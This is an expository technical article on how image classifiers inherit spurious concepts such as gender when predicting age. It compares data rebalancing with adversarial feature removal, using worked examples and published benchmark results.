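# Data rebalancing and adversarial training against spurious-concept transfer in deep networks

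## Spurious concepts, transfer learning and the two defences

Deep networks that classify images often come to rely on a spurious concept, a property of the input that correlates with the label in some data but does not determine it. For example, if most of the old people in a network's training photographs are men and most of the young people are women, the network can score well at classifying faces as "young" or "old" by using gender. When somebody adapts the network to a new set of faces, it may still rely on gender. Two common defences are to balance the new data so that gender no longer predicts age, and to train the network's internal description of a face so that a second network cannot identify gender from it.

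In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman, Jain and colleagues built this case from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for age, gender and other attributes. Their first dataset held 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. The label and the concept agree for the old men and young women, who make up 8,000 of the 10,000 faces. This share, called the predictive correlation and written κ, is therefore 0.8. A κ of 0.5 would mean no correlation, and 1 would mean that label and concept always agree.

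Ordinary training, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does nothing to discourage the network from using gender. It adjusts the network to make its average loss on the data as small as possible. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that this average takes no account of the spurious concept. The network will therefore tend to favour the concept wherever it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the real evidence. A network that used only gender, and ignored wrinkles and grey hair, would label 80% of these faces correctly. Much of the literature treats the same problem under other names, including shortcut learning, dataset bias and simplicity bias.

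### Adapting a network to new data

An image classifier has an encoder and a head. The encoder is a long stack of layers that turns a photograph into a vector, a list of numbers called features (512 of them in ResNet-18, the network Salman and colleagues used). The head is the final layer. For each class, "young" and "old", it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.

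Training an encoder from nothing takes a lot of data. People with a small dataset therefore usually start from a source model, a network that someone has already trained on a first and usually larger dataset, and adapt it to their own target dataset. They can do this in two ways:

- In fixed-feature transfer, they freeze the encoder, throw away the old head and train a new one. Every face still produces the same features as before, and only the weights on those features are new.
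- In full fine-tuning, they let every layer change. The encoder starts from the source model's weights and can move away from them, so the features themselves may come to carry more or less information about gender.

Salman and colleagues adapted their age model to three target datasets of 10,000 new faces each. One contained only women, one was 80% women, and one had equal numbers of women and men. Within each gender, half the faces were young and half were old, so κ was 0.5 in all three datasets and gender did not help predict age.

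Concept transfer occurs when a model adapted to a target task still relies on a spurious concept that the source model learned. Here it would mean that the adapted model still leans towards "old" for men, as Salman and colleagues found. They compared it with a model whose source data had 2,500 faces in each of the four combinations of age and gender. The comparison matters because any age classifier may do somewhat better on one gender than the other for reasons unrelated to its source training. Most papers call the phenomenon bias transfer. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) use that term for cases where a bias in the pre-trained model induces one in the adapted model. They warn that "bias" in this research can mean either unequal performance across groups of people or a spurious link between a group and an output. Concept transfer concerns the second meaning,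 although researchers often detect it through the first.

### The two defences

In rebalancing, engineers resample, reweight or add examples until the spurious concept, such as gender, no longer predicts the label in the target dataset. They then train as usual, and relying on the concept no longer lowers the average loss.

Adversarial removal changes the features. Engineers train a second network, the adversary, to predict gender from the encoder's features. At the same time, they train the encoder to keep the information useful for judging age while making the adversary's predictions no better than guessing.

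"Adversarial training" is the name of two different practices. One is the family to which adversarial removal belongs. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) trained an encoder to produce features from which a second classifier could not tell which of two datasets an input came from. They did this by reversing the classifier's training signal on its way into the encoder. Adversarial removal uses the same method with gender in place of the dataset. In the other practice, engineers alter each training image very slightly, in whatever direction most damages the model's answer, and train the model to answer correctly anyway. This is meant to protect the model against someone who tampers with its inputs, and it involves no second network that guesses a concept.

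Ye and colleagues list this second practice among the remedies for spurious correlations, but the evidence for this is poor. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty networks trained on perturbed images. Most relied more on image backgrounds than ordinary networks did, especially when the training limited the overall size of the perturbation (the ℓ2 norm) rather than the largest change to any one pixel (the ℓ∞ norm). Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, agree that this often happens, but they show in theory and on synthetic data that ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on a spurious correlation when the correlation is moderate or the real signal is easy to separate.

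### Three measurements

To tell whether a defence has worked, researchers need to measure how much the network relies on the spurious concept. The three main ways of measuring this can give different results.

**Worst-group accuracy.** The label and the concept together divide the faces into four groups: young men, young women, old men and old women. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four. The imaginary classifier that uses gender alone has an average accuracy of 80% on faces like those in the first dataset, but it is wrong about every young man and every old woman, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. This is the most common measure in the field, and it requires only test images annotated with both the label and the concept. It does not identify the cause of a low score. For example, old women might be the worst group because the model uses gender, or because makeup makes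 their age harder to judge from a photograph.

A **probe** is a new classifier trained on the features of an already trained model to test whether the concept can be predicted from them. Some papers call it an attacker. To probe the age model, a researcher freezes the encoder, collects the features of a few thousand faces, trains a small classifier to predict gender from them, and tests it on faces it has not seen. If the test set has equal numbers of men and women, guessing would give 50% accuracy.

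The choice of faces matters. Suppose the features hold perfect information about age and none about gender. On faces with κ = 0.8, a probe that labels every old face "man" and every young face "woman" would be right 80% of the time.

**Changing the concept in the input.** The most direct test is to change a person's gender in a photograph, and nothing else, and see whether the prediction changes. Nobody can photograph the same person as both a man and a woman, so researchers use image-editing models. Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, ran an early version of this test on a young/old classifier trained on CelebA. They prevented the editing model from changing age and had it search for other edits that would switch the prediction from "young" to "old". The model added eyeglasses to all three of the women's faces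 they show. Eyeglasses are much more common among people labelled old in CelebA.

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, measured how often a classifier changes its answer when the sex of a CelebA face is edited. Human annotators rejected so many edits that only 230 of 720 pairs remained, which suggests how hard it is to change one thing at a time. An ordinary classifier for blond hair changed its answer on 10.26% of the pairs.

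A low count does not rule out bias, however. One training method reduced the count to 2.53%, but the gap between men and women with the same true hair colour grew from 47 to 51 percentage points on ordinary test photographs. Jung and colleagues attribute this to properties such as hair length that correlate with sex but that the edit does not change, so a classifier can ignore the jawline and beard and still use the hair.

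### Encoding and use

A network encodes a concept if a probe can recover it from the features, and uses the concept if changing it changes the prediction. Much of the disagreement about the two defences comes from this distinction, and a toy case shows how much encoding and use can differ.

Suppose the encoder produces two numbers for each face, *a* and *g*. The first, *a*, measures signs of ageing and runs from −1 to +1. The second, *g*, is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The head classifies a face as "old" when its score is above zero. Head A uses *a* alone as its score, while head B uses *a* + 0.5*g*.

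| Face | *a* | *g* | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young man | −0.3 | +1 | −0.3, young | +0.2, old |
| The same face, edited to a woman | −0.3 | −1 | −0.3, young | −0.8, young |
| Old woman | +0.3 | −1 | +0.3, old | −0.2, young |
| The same face, edited to a man | +0.3 | +1 | +0.3, old | +0.8, old |

A probe for gender scores 100% in both cases, since the sign of *g* gives the gender. With head A, editing the gender never changes the answer, so the concept is encoded but not used. With head B, the edit changes the answer for both people, and both unedited faces get the wrong label. The features are identical, so no probe on them could distinguish the two models. Setting the weight on *g* to zero would repair head B without changing the encoder, which is the idea behind correcting only the final classifier.

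Real networks behave like head A more often than early users of probes assumed. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still predicted tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for the same design trained on an equal amount of unrestricted text. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy for that design fell to about 61%. People who adapt a source model often encounter the same situation, because its features contain information that the new task does not need.

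In a more recent example with images, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without a certain microscope-lens mark, then tested it on pictures with the mark inserted. The early layers encoded the mark and the later layers filtered it out. Still, as the researchers strengthened the correlation between the mark and melanoma in the test pictures, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the mark rose to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts and classes. The model could not have learned to rely on a mark it had never seen in training, so the probe was picking up the correlation in the test data, much as in the 80% example above.

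Errors in the other direction occur too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping in activations from another image changed the model's count even where probes could recover little information about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count well from parts of the network that no longer affected the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internal workings of networks, adds that low probe accuracy may mean only that the probe is too simple.

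A better test of whether a network uses a concept is to remove the concept from its features and see how the predictions change. Elazar and colleagues did this for language models in 2021, and removed randomly chosen directions as a control. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they found no correlation between how well a property can be decoded with a probe and how much the task depends on it.

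### Where researchers disagree

A balanced target dataset may not overwrite what the source model learned. With equal numbers in all four groups, gender no longer helps to predict age, but the features may already encode gender, and training does not necessarily remove information just because it has stopped being useful. Ramos and colleagues summarise conflicting earlier results. More recently, *SWiFT* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a whole network on rebalanced data sometimes left it less fair than before. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), reliance on text in the corner of chest X-rays persisted after full fine-tuning in 121 of 123 images, although relying on that text still improved predictions on the new data.

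Even a perfect balance of men and women does not guarantee that features correlated with gender are balanced too. Long hair, makeup and beards could each still correlate with age within one gender, and an engineer who counted only men and women would not notice.

In adversarial removal, the adversary's accuracy can fall to chance either because the features no longer encode gender or because that adversary was too weak to detect it. Researchers disagree about how strongly chance accuracy indicates that gender has been removed, and about whether testing the features with a new probe would resolve the question.

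Ye and colleagues also observe that spurious correlations often come from useful context, such as the grass around a cow, and ask whether eliminating them is a good strategy overall. Age may well show differently in men's and women's faces, so a model with no information about gender could be worse at judging the age of both.

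## Balancing the target data: how it works and the case for it

A network learns to use gender because doing so lowers its average loss. The argument for balancing the target data is that using gender then no longer lowers the loss. Engineers also do not have to change the network or the way they train it.

In a sample of 1,000 faces with the same proportions as the first dataset of Salman and colleagues, there are 400 old men, 400 young women, 100 young men and 100 old women. The rule that predicts age from gender alone is correct for 80% of these faces, but it would be correct for only half if all four groups were the same size.

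Relying on gender raises the loss on balanced data. Suppose a network gives every man a score of +0.5 and every woman −0.5, where a positive score means "old". Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the loss for a face is 0.47 when its score has the correct sign and 0.97 when it has the wrong one. The average over the original 1,000 faces is 0.57, lower than the 0.69 from scoring every face zero. With equal groups the average rises to 0.72, so scoring every face zero gives a lower loss. Minimising the loss therefore favours removing a lean towards "old" for men that a network brings from its source task.

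### Discarding and reweighting images

The simplest way to balance the 1,000 faces is subsampling, which cuts every group to the size of the smallest. That leaves 100 faces in each of the four groups and discards the other 600.

Reweighting keeps every face but makes some count for more. Engineers multiply the loss on each face by P(y)P(a)/P(y,a), where P(y) is the share of faces with that label, P(a) the share with that gender, and P(y,a) the share with both. Half the faces are old and half are men, so a quarter would be old men if age and gender were unrelated. The actual share is 0.4, so each old man gets a weight of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. Young women get the same weight, while young men and old women get 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. Each group then has a total weight of 250, and the accuracy of the rule that uses only gender falls from 80% to 50%. Engineers can get the same effect by drawing the rarer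 faces into training batches more often.

*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the best possible predictor on data reweighted this way uses only a part of the image that the concept does not affect. Its expected loss then stays the same however the correlation between label and concept changes later. The conditions are that the label and the concept are correlated without either causing the other, that the label shows in some part of the image that the concept does not affect, and that every combination of label and concept occurs in the data. A bird pasted onto a background fits these conditions well, but faces fit them less well if age looks different in men and women.

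The proof is about the best predictor, which a network trained on limited data may not reach. Makar and colleagues point out that reweighting by itself gives high variance. In the example, each young man counts as two and a half people, so any oddity in those 100 photographs also counts two and a half times. If the dataset had no young men, reweighting could not balance it.

The weights can become extreme when one class is rare. The formula above preserves the overall shares of each label and each gender. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes a common alternative that gives every group the same total weight. Both schemes give the same weights for the 1,000 faces, but they differ for CelebA when the task is to classify hair as blond or not blond. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. Each gets a weight of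 about 7 under the first scheme and about 29 under the second.

### How well simple balancing works

Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared subsampling and reweighting with more elaborate methods on four benchmarks:

- CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the concept.
- Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land.
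- MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" correlate with the label "contradiction".
- CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of groups such as women or Muslims correlate with the label "toxic".

Worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% for ordinary training, 78.4% for reweighting and 78.8% for subsampling. The best of the elaborate methods, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), reached 80.5%. Throughout training, it shifts weight towards whichever group has the highest loss. Nearly all of its lead came from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and neither form of balancing reached 70%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because the telltale words appear in only a small share of MultiNLI sentences, so balancing sacrifices a lot of data to remove a mild correlation.

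The most striking result is on Waterbirds, whose training set has 4,795 photographs but only 56 of waterbirds on land. Subsampling all four groups to that size leaves 224 photographs. A network that started from ImageNet features and trained on those 224 reached 89.1% accuracy on its worst group, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training on the full set. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues took this partly as a warning that the benchmarks may be too easy.

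Subsampling and reweighting behave differently in long training runs, though they look equivalent on paper. A large network can eventually fit every training example, including the rare ones, by memorising them. The loss is then close to zero on all of them, so the example weights hardly matter. For logistic regression on separable data, it is a theorem that without regularisation the final boundary depends on which examples are present and not on their weights. Subsampling can still move the boundary because it changes which examples are present. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues removed early stopping and strong weight decay, which both limit memorisation, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and by only 1.5 for subsampling. They recommend trying subsampling first, since it is also much faster.

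Both methods require a concept label for every training image. They also require labels for the validation images, which engineers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Choosing by average validation accuracy instead of using these labels lowered subsampling's score by 10.4 points and reweighting's by 17.2. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that concept labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

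These experiments tested whether balancing prevents a network from learning a correlation in the data it is being trained on. None of the starting networks had been deliberately trained to rely on the concept, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about concept transfer.

### Adding images

Engineers can also balance the 1,000 faces by adding to them. The most direct way is to collect photographs of 300 more young men and 300 more old women, which gives 400 faces in each group. If such photographs are hard to find, an image generator can produce the extra faces.

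A third option, counterfactual augmentation, changes the concept and keeps the label. An editing model changes the gender of each face, turning an old man into an old woman, for example. Adding the edited copies gives 2,000 faces, 500 in each group. Every face now appears once as a man and once as a woman with the same label, so gender cannot help predict age. This works only if the editor changes gender without altering the signs of age. The rejected edits in the study by Jung and colleagues suggest that engineers should expect to discard many images.

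| Method | What the 1,000 faces become | What engineers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | 400 faces, 100 per group | The gender of every face |
| Reweighting | 1,000 faces with weights of 0.625 or 2.5 | The gender of every face |
| Collecting | 1,600 faces, 400 per group | Which groups are rare, and where to find them |
| Generating | 1,600 faces, 600 of them synthetic | Which groups are rare, and how to describe or imitate them |
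| Counterfactual augmentation | 2,000 faces, 500 per group | How to change gender and nothing else |

Each of these methods requires someone to identify gender as the problem. None comes with any guarantee about unlabelled features that correlate with gender, such as long hair.

### Generating the rare groups

Image generators learn from correlated data too. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* that Stable Diffusion often put the bird on water when asked for a waterbird on land. They therefore fine-tuned the generator on real images from each group and produced 5,000 new images per group. They trained a classifier on the best 75% of these, then retrained only its head on the real photographs, because fine-tuning the whole network on biased photographs could bring the bias back.

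This approach helps most when rare groups are almost absent from the training data. In one test, Basu and colleagues put 99.9% of the training images in the groups where label and concept agree. They had too few images of blond men to learn from, so they created synthetic ones with a generator trained on blond women. They report that their classifiers beat group DRO by a large margin at this level of imbalance.

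Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, do the reverse of counterfactual augmentation by repainting the object that determines the label and keeping the background. A landbird in a forest becomes a waterbird in the same forest. Many of the generated images are unusable and have to be filtered out. On MetaShift, a benchmark where cats usually appear with sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, the filter rejected 299 of the 400 dog photographs that the method tried to turn into cats. In many of these photographs, the dog was tiny or missing. Filtering mattered most on CelebA, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 81.7% to 85.8%.

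Both methods use some concept labels. Basu and colleagues use them to sort the training images, and Yazdan Parast and colleagues use them to tune their settings. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) uses none. It sorts the images of each class into clusters of similar-looking images, on the assumption that images with the same background, or of people of the same gender, will tend to fall in the same cluster. It then generates more images for the small clusters. Finally, it generates a second set of images, with equal numbers for each cluster or group of near-identical clusters, and uses this set to retrain the classifier's last layer.

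Most of their improvement seems to come from that last step. Adding the targeted images to the training set raised worst-group accuracy only from 73.2% to 77.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 49.8% on CelebA, while the full method reached 89.5% and 85.7%. One likely reason for the small gains is that the original photographs still made up half of the enlarged training set, so much of the correlation may have remained. Adding the same number of images from a prompt that named only the class slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on both benchmarks.

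The problem also arises outside photography. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) corrects a generator that would otherwise reproduce the correlations in its training data. On LSAC, a dataset about law students, a classifier trained on the corrected output was right for 77.7% of non-white students, compared with 75.5% for one trained on the uncorrected output. One of the simpler baselines did equally well, and the figures come from a single run.

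### Guessing the groups

Other methods balance the existing images but infer which ones belong to the rare groups. An early example, *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022), trains a model on a small set of images with concept labels and uses it to predict the concept for the rest. More recent methods try to do without these labels.

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare each image's features with the average for each class. If gender dominates the features, the average "old" face will look male and the average "young" face female. An old woman's face may then be closer to the average young face than to the average old one, which marks it as a likely exception. They use these guesses to find a transformation of the features that suppresses the spurious concept, then train a new classifier on a balanced sample.

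Li and colleagues prove that the guess is correct in a simple mathematical model, provided that the spurious signal is strong enough. With a correlation like that of the 1,000 faces, where κ is 0.8, the spurious signal has to be about 1.3 times as strong as the real one. Below that threshold, no old woman lands on the wrong side, so the method has nothing to correct. They acknowledge that the method may miss weaker biases.

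Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, first train a network to be as biased as possible. After each pass through the data, they give more weight to the images it already classifies well, which are mostly those where label and concept agree. Images on which its loss stays high are probably those where label and concept disagree. They then train a second network to learn what the first did not, and use its losses to measure how difficult each image is apart from the concept. Using scores from both networks, they select 10% of the images and train an ordinary classifier on those alone.

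On Waterbirds, this classifier reached 91.9% accuracy on its worst group. Ordinary training balanced by the true groups reached 90.0% when it used the full dataset and 92.7% when it used a random 10%, so the guessed groups worked about as well as the true ones. The method also scored 83.4% on a set of coloured digits and 84.3% on UrbanCars-B, another benchmark with a known spurious correlation.

The choice of 10% matters, however, because the method picks the apparent exceptions first. Exceptions make up 5% of Waterbirds, so a 10% selection is roughly balanced. If the method identified the exceptions perfectly among the 1,000 faces, all 100 selected would be young men and old women, which would reverse the correlation.

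The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Where there are two numbers, the first is the result of ordinary training in the same paper. Fazla and Hashemi weight both classes equally in this baseline. The figures for Basu and colleagues are the ones Luo and colleagues quote.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Uses concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | 88.1 | 84.1 | – | Yes |
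| Yazdan Parast and colleagues | 74.6 → 93.0 | 42.2 → 85.8 | 67.0 → 81.2 | For tuning |
| Luo and colleagues | 73.2 → 89.5 | 44.6 → 85.7 | 64.2 → 79.1 | No |
| Li and colleagues | 72.6 → 91.1 | 47.2 → 84.3 | – | No |
| Fazla and Hashemi | 81.2 → 91.9 | – | 73.2 → 79.4 | No |

The gains on CelebA look enormous because the starting points are low. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% from ordinary training on the same task, probably because they chose every setting by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images. The newer methods improve on that figure by about five or six points, and their main achievement is doing so with fewer concept labels.

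### Correcting a biased source model

The best evidence that balancing counters concept transfer comes from *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* by Wang and Russakovsky (2023). They finetuned every layer of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network.

They first asked when a network inherits bias. They trained one source model to tell men from women in CelebA, and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively. They then adapted each model to 11 other attributes, using 1,024 images each time, and measured the gap in false positives, meaning how much more often the network wrongly reported an attribute, such as earrings, for women than for men. Starting from the gender model produced more bias than starting from the others for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes, but not for the other seven attributes.

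Three factors made inheritance more likely:

- A strong correlation between gender and the attribute in the target data. Wang and Russakovsky measure this by the share of women among the people who have the attribute, which they call the correlation level.
- An attribute that is hard to see compared with gender. They tested this by training a network on images where the two always coincided, then checking which one it had learned. Eyeglasses are easy to see in this sense, and a slightly open mouth is not.
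- A small number of target images.

A regression over 22 cases supported the first two factors, although the estimates were imprecise. The effect was 2.19 for the correlation level (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and 1.30 for visibility (0.27 to 2.34).

To study the third factor, Wang and Russakovsky varied the size of the target dataset from 16 images to about 130,000. The gender model and the comparison model became equally biased at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are harder to see and more strongly correlated with gender. With enough images, the choice of source model no longer affected the bias. Both networks could still be biased, though, because they could learn the correlation in the target data.

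More data did not always help. When Wang and Russakovsky deliberately skewed a version of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the difference between the two source models grew as the target dataset went from 1,000 to 10,000 images. They suspect the skew was so strong that keeping the inherited correlation helped the network. That fits the argument for balancing, since extra images should reduce a bias only if the bias doesn't help the network predict their labels.

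They then changed the correlation in the target data. For bags under the eyes, they set the correlation level of the test images to 20%, so that four fifths of the people with eyebags were men. If half the people have eyebags and half are women, a level of 20% corresponds to a κ of 0.8, as in the 1,000 faces, and a level of 50% would be full balance. The next table shows the results for MoCo, a source model trained on unlabeled photographs. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random face with eyebags above a random face without them, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A negative gap means more false positives for men.

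| Correlation level in the target data | AUC, new images | Gap, new images | AUC, reweighting | Gap, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test images | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Moving from 20% to 30% cut the gap by about two fifths with no loss of AUC, and at 40% the gap had almost disappeared. Reweighting the existing images helped less, probably because it makes the same few women with eyebags count for more and adds no new ones. Reweighting is still useful to someone who cannot collect more photographs.

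The networks with the smallest gaps had trained on data that did not match the test data, although engineers normally want the two to match. A network can rely on gender because of the features it inherited and because of the correlation in the target data, and matching the target data to the test data leaves both in place. Wang and Russakovsky therefore weaken the correlation beyond what the test data would suggest, to compensate for the source model as well. With only 128 target images, they had to weaken it further. The correction eventually lowers AUC somewhat because gender is a useful clue on test images where most people with eyebags are men.

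The results on COCO were noisier but showed the same pattern. For recognising chairs, a source model trained on photographs of places had a higher AUC than MoCo, 0.84 against 0.81, but also a larger gap, −0.024 against −0.015. Raising the correlation level from 20% to 40% reduced the places model's gap to −0.002 and left its AUC at 0.84. Wang and Russakovsky conclude that engineers can usually pick the source model that performs best and correct its bias through the target data. This also takes far less work than rebuilding the source model's enormous dataset.

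They acknowledge several limits to these results. All their experiments used ResNet-50, and they left much larger models to future work. They treated gender as binary and studied one concept at a time, whereas a real task may involve several biases whose corrections conflict. They also measured the networks' errors without probing their features, so networks with almost no gap may still have encoded gender. Because they let every layer change, they describe their results as an upper bound on what fine-tuning can do. They think Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because those experiments froze some of the layers.

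## Adversarial removal: how it works and the case for it

Balancing the numbers of men and women can leave unlabelled signs of gender, such as long hair, correlated with the label. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, add that these signs can also come from elsewhere in the image. Even with equal numbers of men and women cooking, a network may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. It may then predict "cooking" too often for women, because they appear with children more often than men do.

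Adversarial removal changes the features rather than the training data. If the features carry no information about gender, no head built on them can use gender, whatever data it is trained on. Engineers still need to know the gender of the person in each training image, but they don't have to list the visible signs of gender. Long hair, makeup or a nearby child all help an adversary predict gender, so training the encoder against the adversary should suppress all of them.

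This matters most when other people will reuse the encoder. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) used group DRO to train a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, and its worst-group accuracy reached 86.3%. When they froze the encoder and trained a new head on the original, unbalanced photographs, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as with an encoder from ordinary training (40.0%). When they added a penalty that pulled together the average features of men and women with the same hair colour, the new head reached 64.1%, and a probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 92.5% to 72.2%. The penalty involves no adversary, but the result supports the premise behind adversarial removal that a new head is less likely to rely on gender when gender is harder to predict from the features.

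### The training procedure

The adversary is usually a small network of a few layers that reads the same features as the head. The task loss *T* is high when the head gets age wrong, and the adversary's loss *A* is high when the adversary gets gender wrong. Training adjusts the head to lower *T*, the adversary to lower *A*, and the encoder to lower *T* while raising *A*.

With *f* for the encoder, *h* for the head and *d* for the adversary, the objective is

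min over *f*, *h* · max over *d* · [ *T*(*f*, *h*) − λ*A*(*f*, *d*) ]

Because *A* has a minus sign, maximizing over *d* gives the adversary with the lowest loss. Engineers choose λ, which sets how much defeating the adversary counts in the encoder's objective. The goal is a saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing only its own weights.

Standard software cannot optimise this directly, because it lowers every loss it is given. Working back from the output to the first layer, it computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with each weight, and then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Doing this with the adversary's loss would train the encoder to reveal gender more clearly.

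Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved the problem with a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back to the encoder. The adversary's weights come after the layer, so they receive the ordinary gradient and the adversary keeps improving. The layer has no weights to learn, and the rest of training is standard.

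Engineers discard the adversary when training ends. In *Causal-Adversarial Probing of Clinical Covariates for Prostate MRI Grading* (2026), for example, the adversary predicts a clinical variable during training, but the finished model needs only the scan as input.

### One update in numbers

Head B from the earlier toy case shows what the layer does. The encoder produced a measure of ageing, *a*, and a gender feature, *g*, which was +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. Suppose now that the encoder multiplies *g* by a weight *w*, which starts at 1. The head's score for "old" is *a* + 0.5*wg*. The adversary's score for "man" is *uwg*, where *u* is its own weight and also starts at 1. For an old man with *a* = 0.3, one update with λ = 1 goes as follows:

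1. The head's score is 0.8 and the adversary's is 1. Both are right, with losses of 0.371 and 0.313.
2. The gradient with respect to *w* is −0.155 for the task loss and −0.269 for the adversary's loss. Both are negative, so a larger *w* would help both the head and the adversary.
3. The gradient-reversal layer turns −0.269 into +0.269. The encoder receives a total of −0.155 + 0.269 = +0.114.
4. With a step size of 0.1, *w* falls from 1 to 0.989. Without the adversary it would have risen to 1.016.

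The same update raises *u* to 1.027 and the head's weight on the gender feature from 0.5 to 0.531. The head and the adversary now both depend on gender slightly more, while the encoder supplies slightly less of it.

For an old woman with the same *a*, head B gives the wrong answer, and the task loss alone pushes *w* down. Across the 1,000 faces with a κ of 0.8, if *a* is 0.3 for every old face and −0.3 for every young one, the average task gradient is −0.069. Any λ above about 0.26 then makes *w* shrink at this first step. With four equal groups, the average would be +0.060, and *w* would shrink without an adversary.

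### Why a perfect adversary would remove the concept

An adversary can still use the gender feature after it shrinks. If *w* fell to 0.1, an adversary with *u* = 10 would predict gender exactly as well as before. Only *w* = 0 prevents such an adversary from using the feature.

Mutual information expresses this in general terms. It measures how much the features reduce uncertainty about the concept, and it is zero only when the two are statistically independent:

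*I*(features; concept) = *H*(concept) − *H*(concept | features)

Here *H*(concept) is the uncertainty about gender before seeing the features, which is ln 2, or 0.693, when half the faces are men. *H*(concept | features) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The average cross-entropy loss of the best possible adversary equals this remaining uncertainty, so for a perfect adversary

*A* = *H*(concept) − *I*(features; concept)

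The encoder cannot change how many men and women are in the data, so it can raise a perfect adversary's loss only by reducing the mutual information *I*. The whole objective then becomes minimising *T* + λ*I*, apart from a constant. Müller and Berens (2026) give the same argument without the entropy terms in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They argue that an optimal adversary's loss can rise only if the concept becomes harder to predict from the features. Once *I* reaches zero, the predictions of every possible head are also independent of gender, because a head's only input is the features.

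A real adversary may have a higher loss than the best possible one, in which case 0.693 − *A* underestimates the mutual information. In the worked example, the estimate is 0.693 − 0.313 = 0.380, although the features reveal gender completely, so the true value is 0.693.

### Choosing λ

At λ = 0 the adversary has no effect on the encoder. As λ rises, the encoder discards more task-relevant information to remove the concept. Some loss is unavoidable if age and gender are correlated in the data, because features that predict age also partly predict gender. In the extreme case, the encoder could produce the same features for every face, which would prevent any adversary from recovering gender but make the head useless. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, describes methods that guard against this collapse by also requiring the model to reconstruct its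 input.

Large values of λ can make training unstable, partly because the encoder is rewarded for making the adversary wrong as well as for making it uncertain. Suppose that one large step takes *w* from 1 to −1 in the toy case. The adversary now labels every man a woman and every woman a man, and its loss jumps to 1.31, well above the 0.693 it would get by guessing. This high loss counts as success for the encoder, but the features reveal gender as clearly as before. The adversary then learns to reverse its predictions, which undoes the encoder's gain. A larger λ can make these jumps larger, and it reduces the task loss's influence on the encoder.

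Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried values from 0.5 to 5. Above 5, training became extremely unstable, and accuracy on the main task never rose above the 50% expected from guessing.

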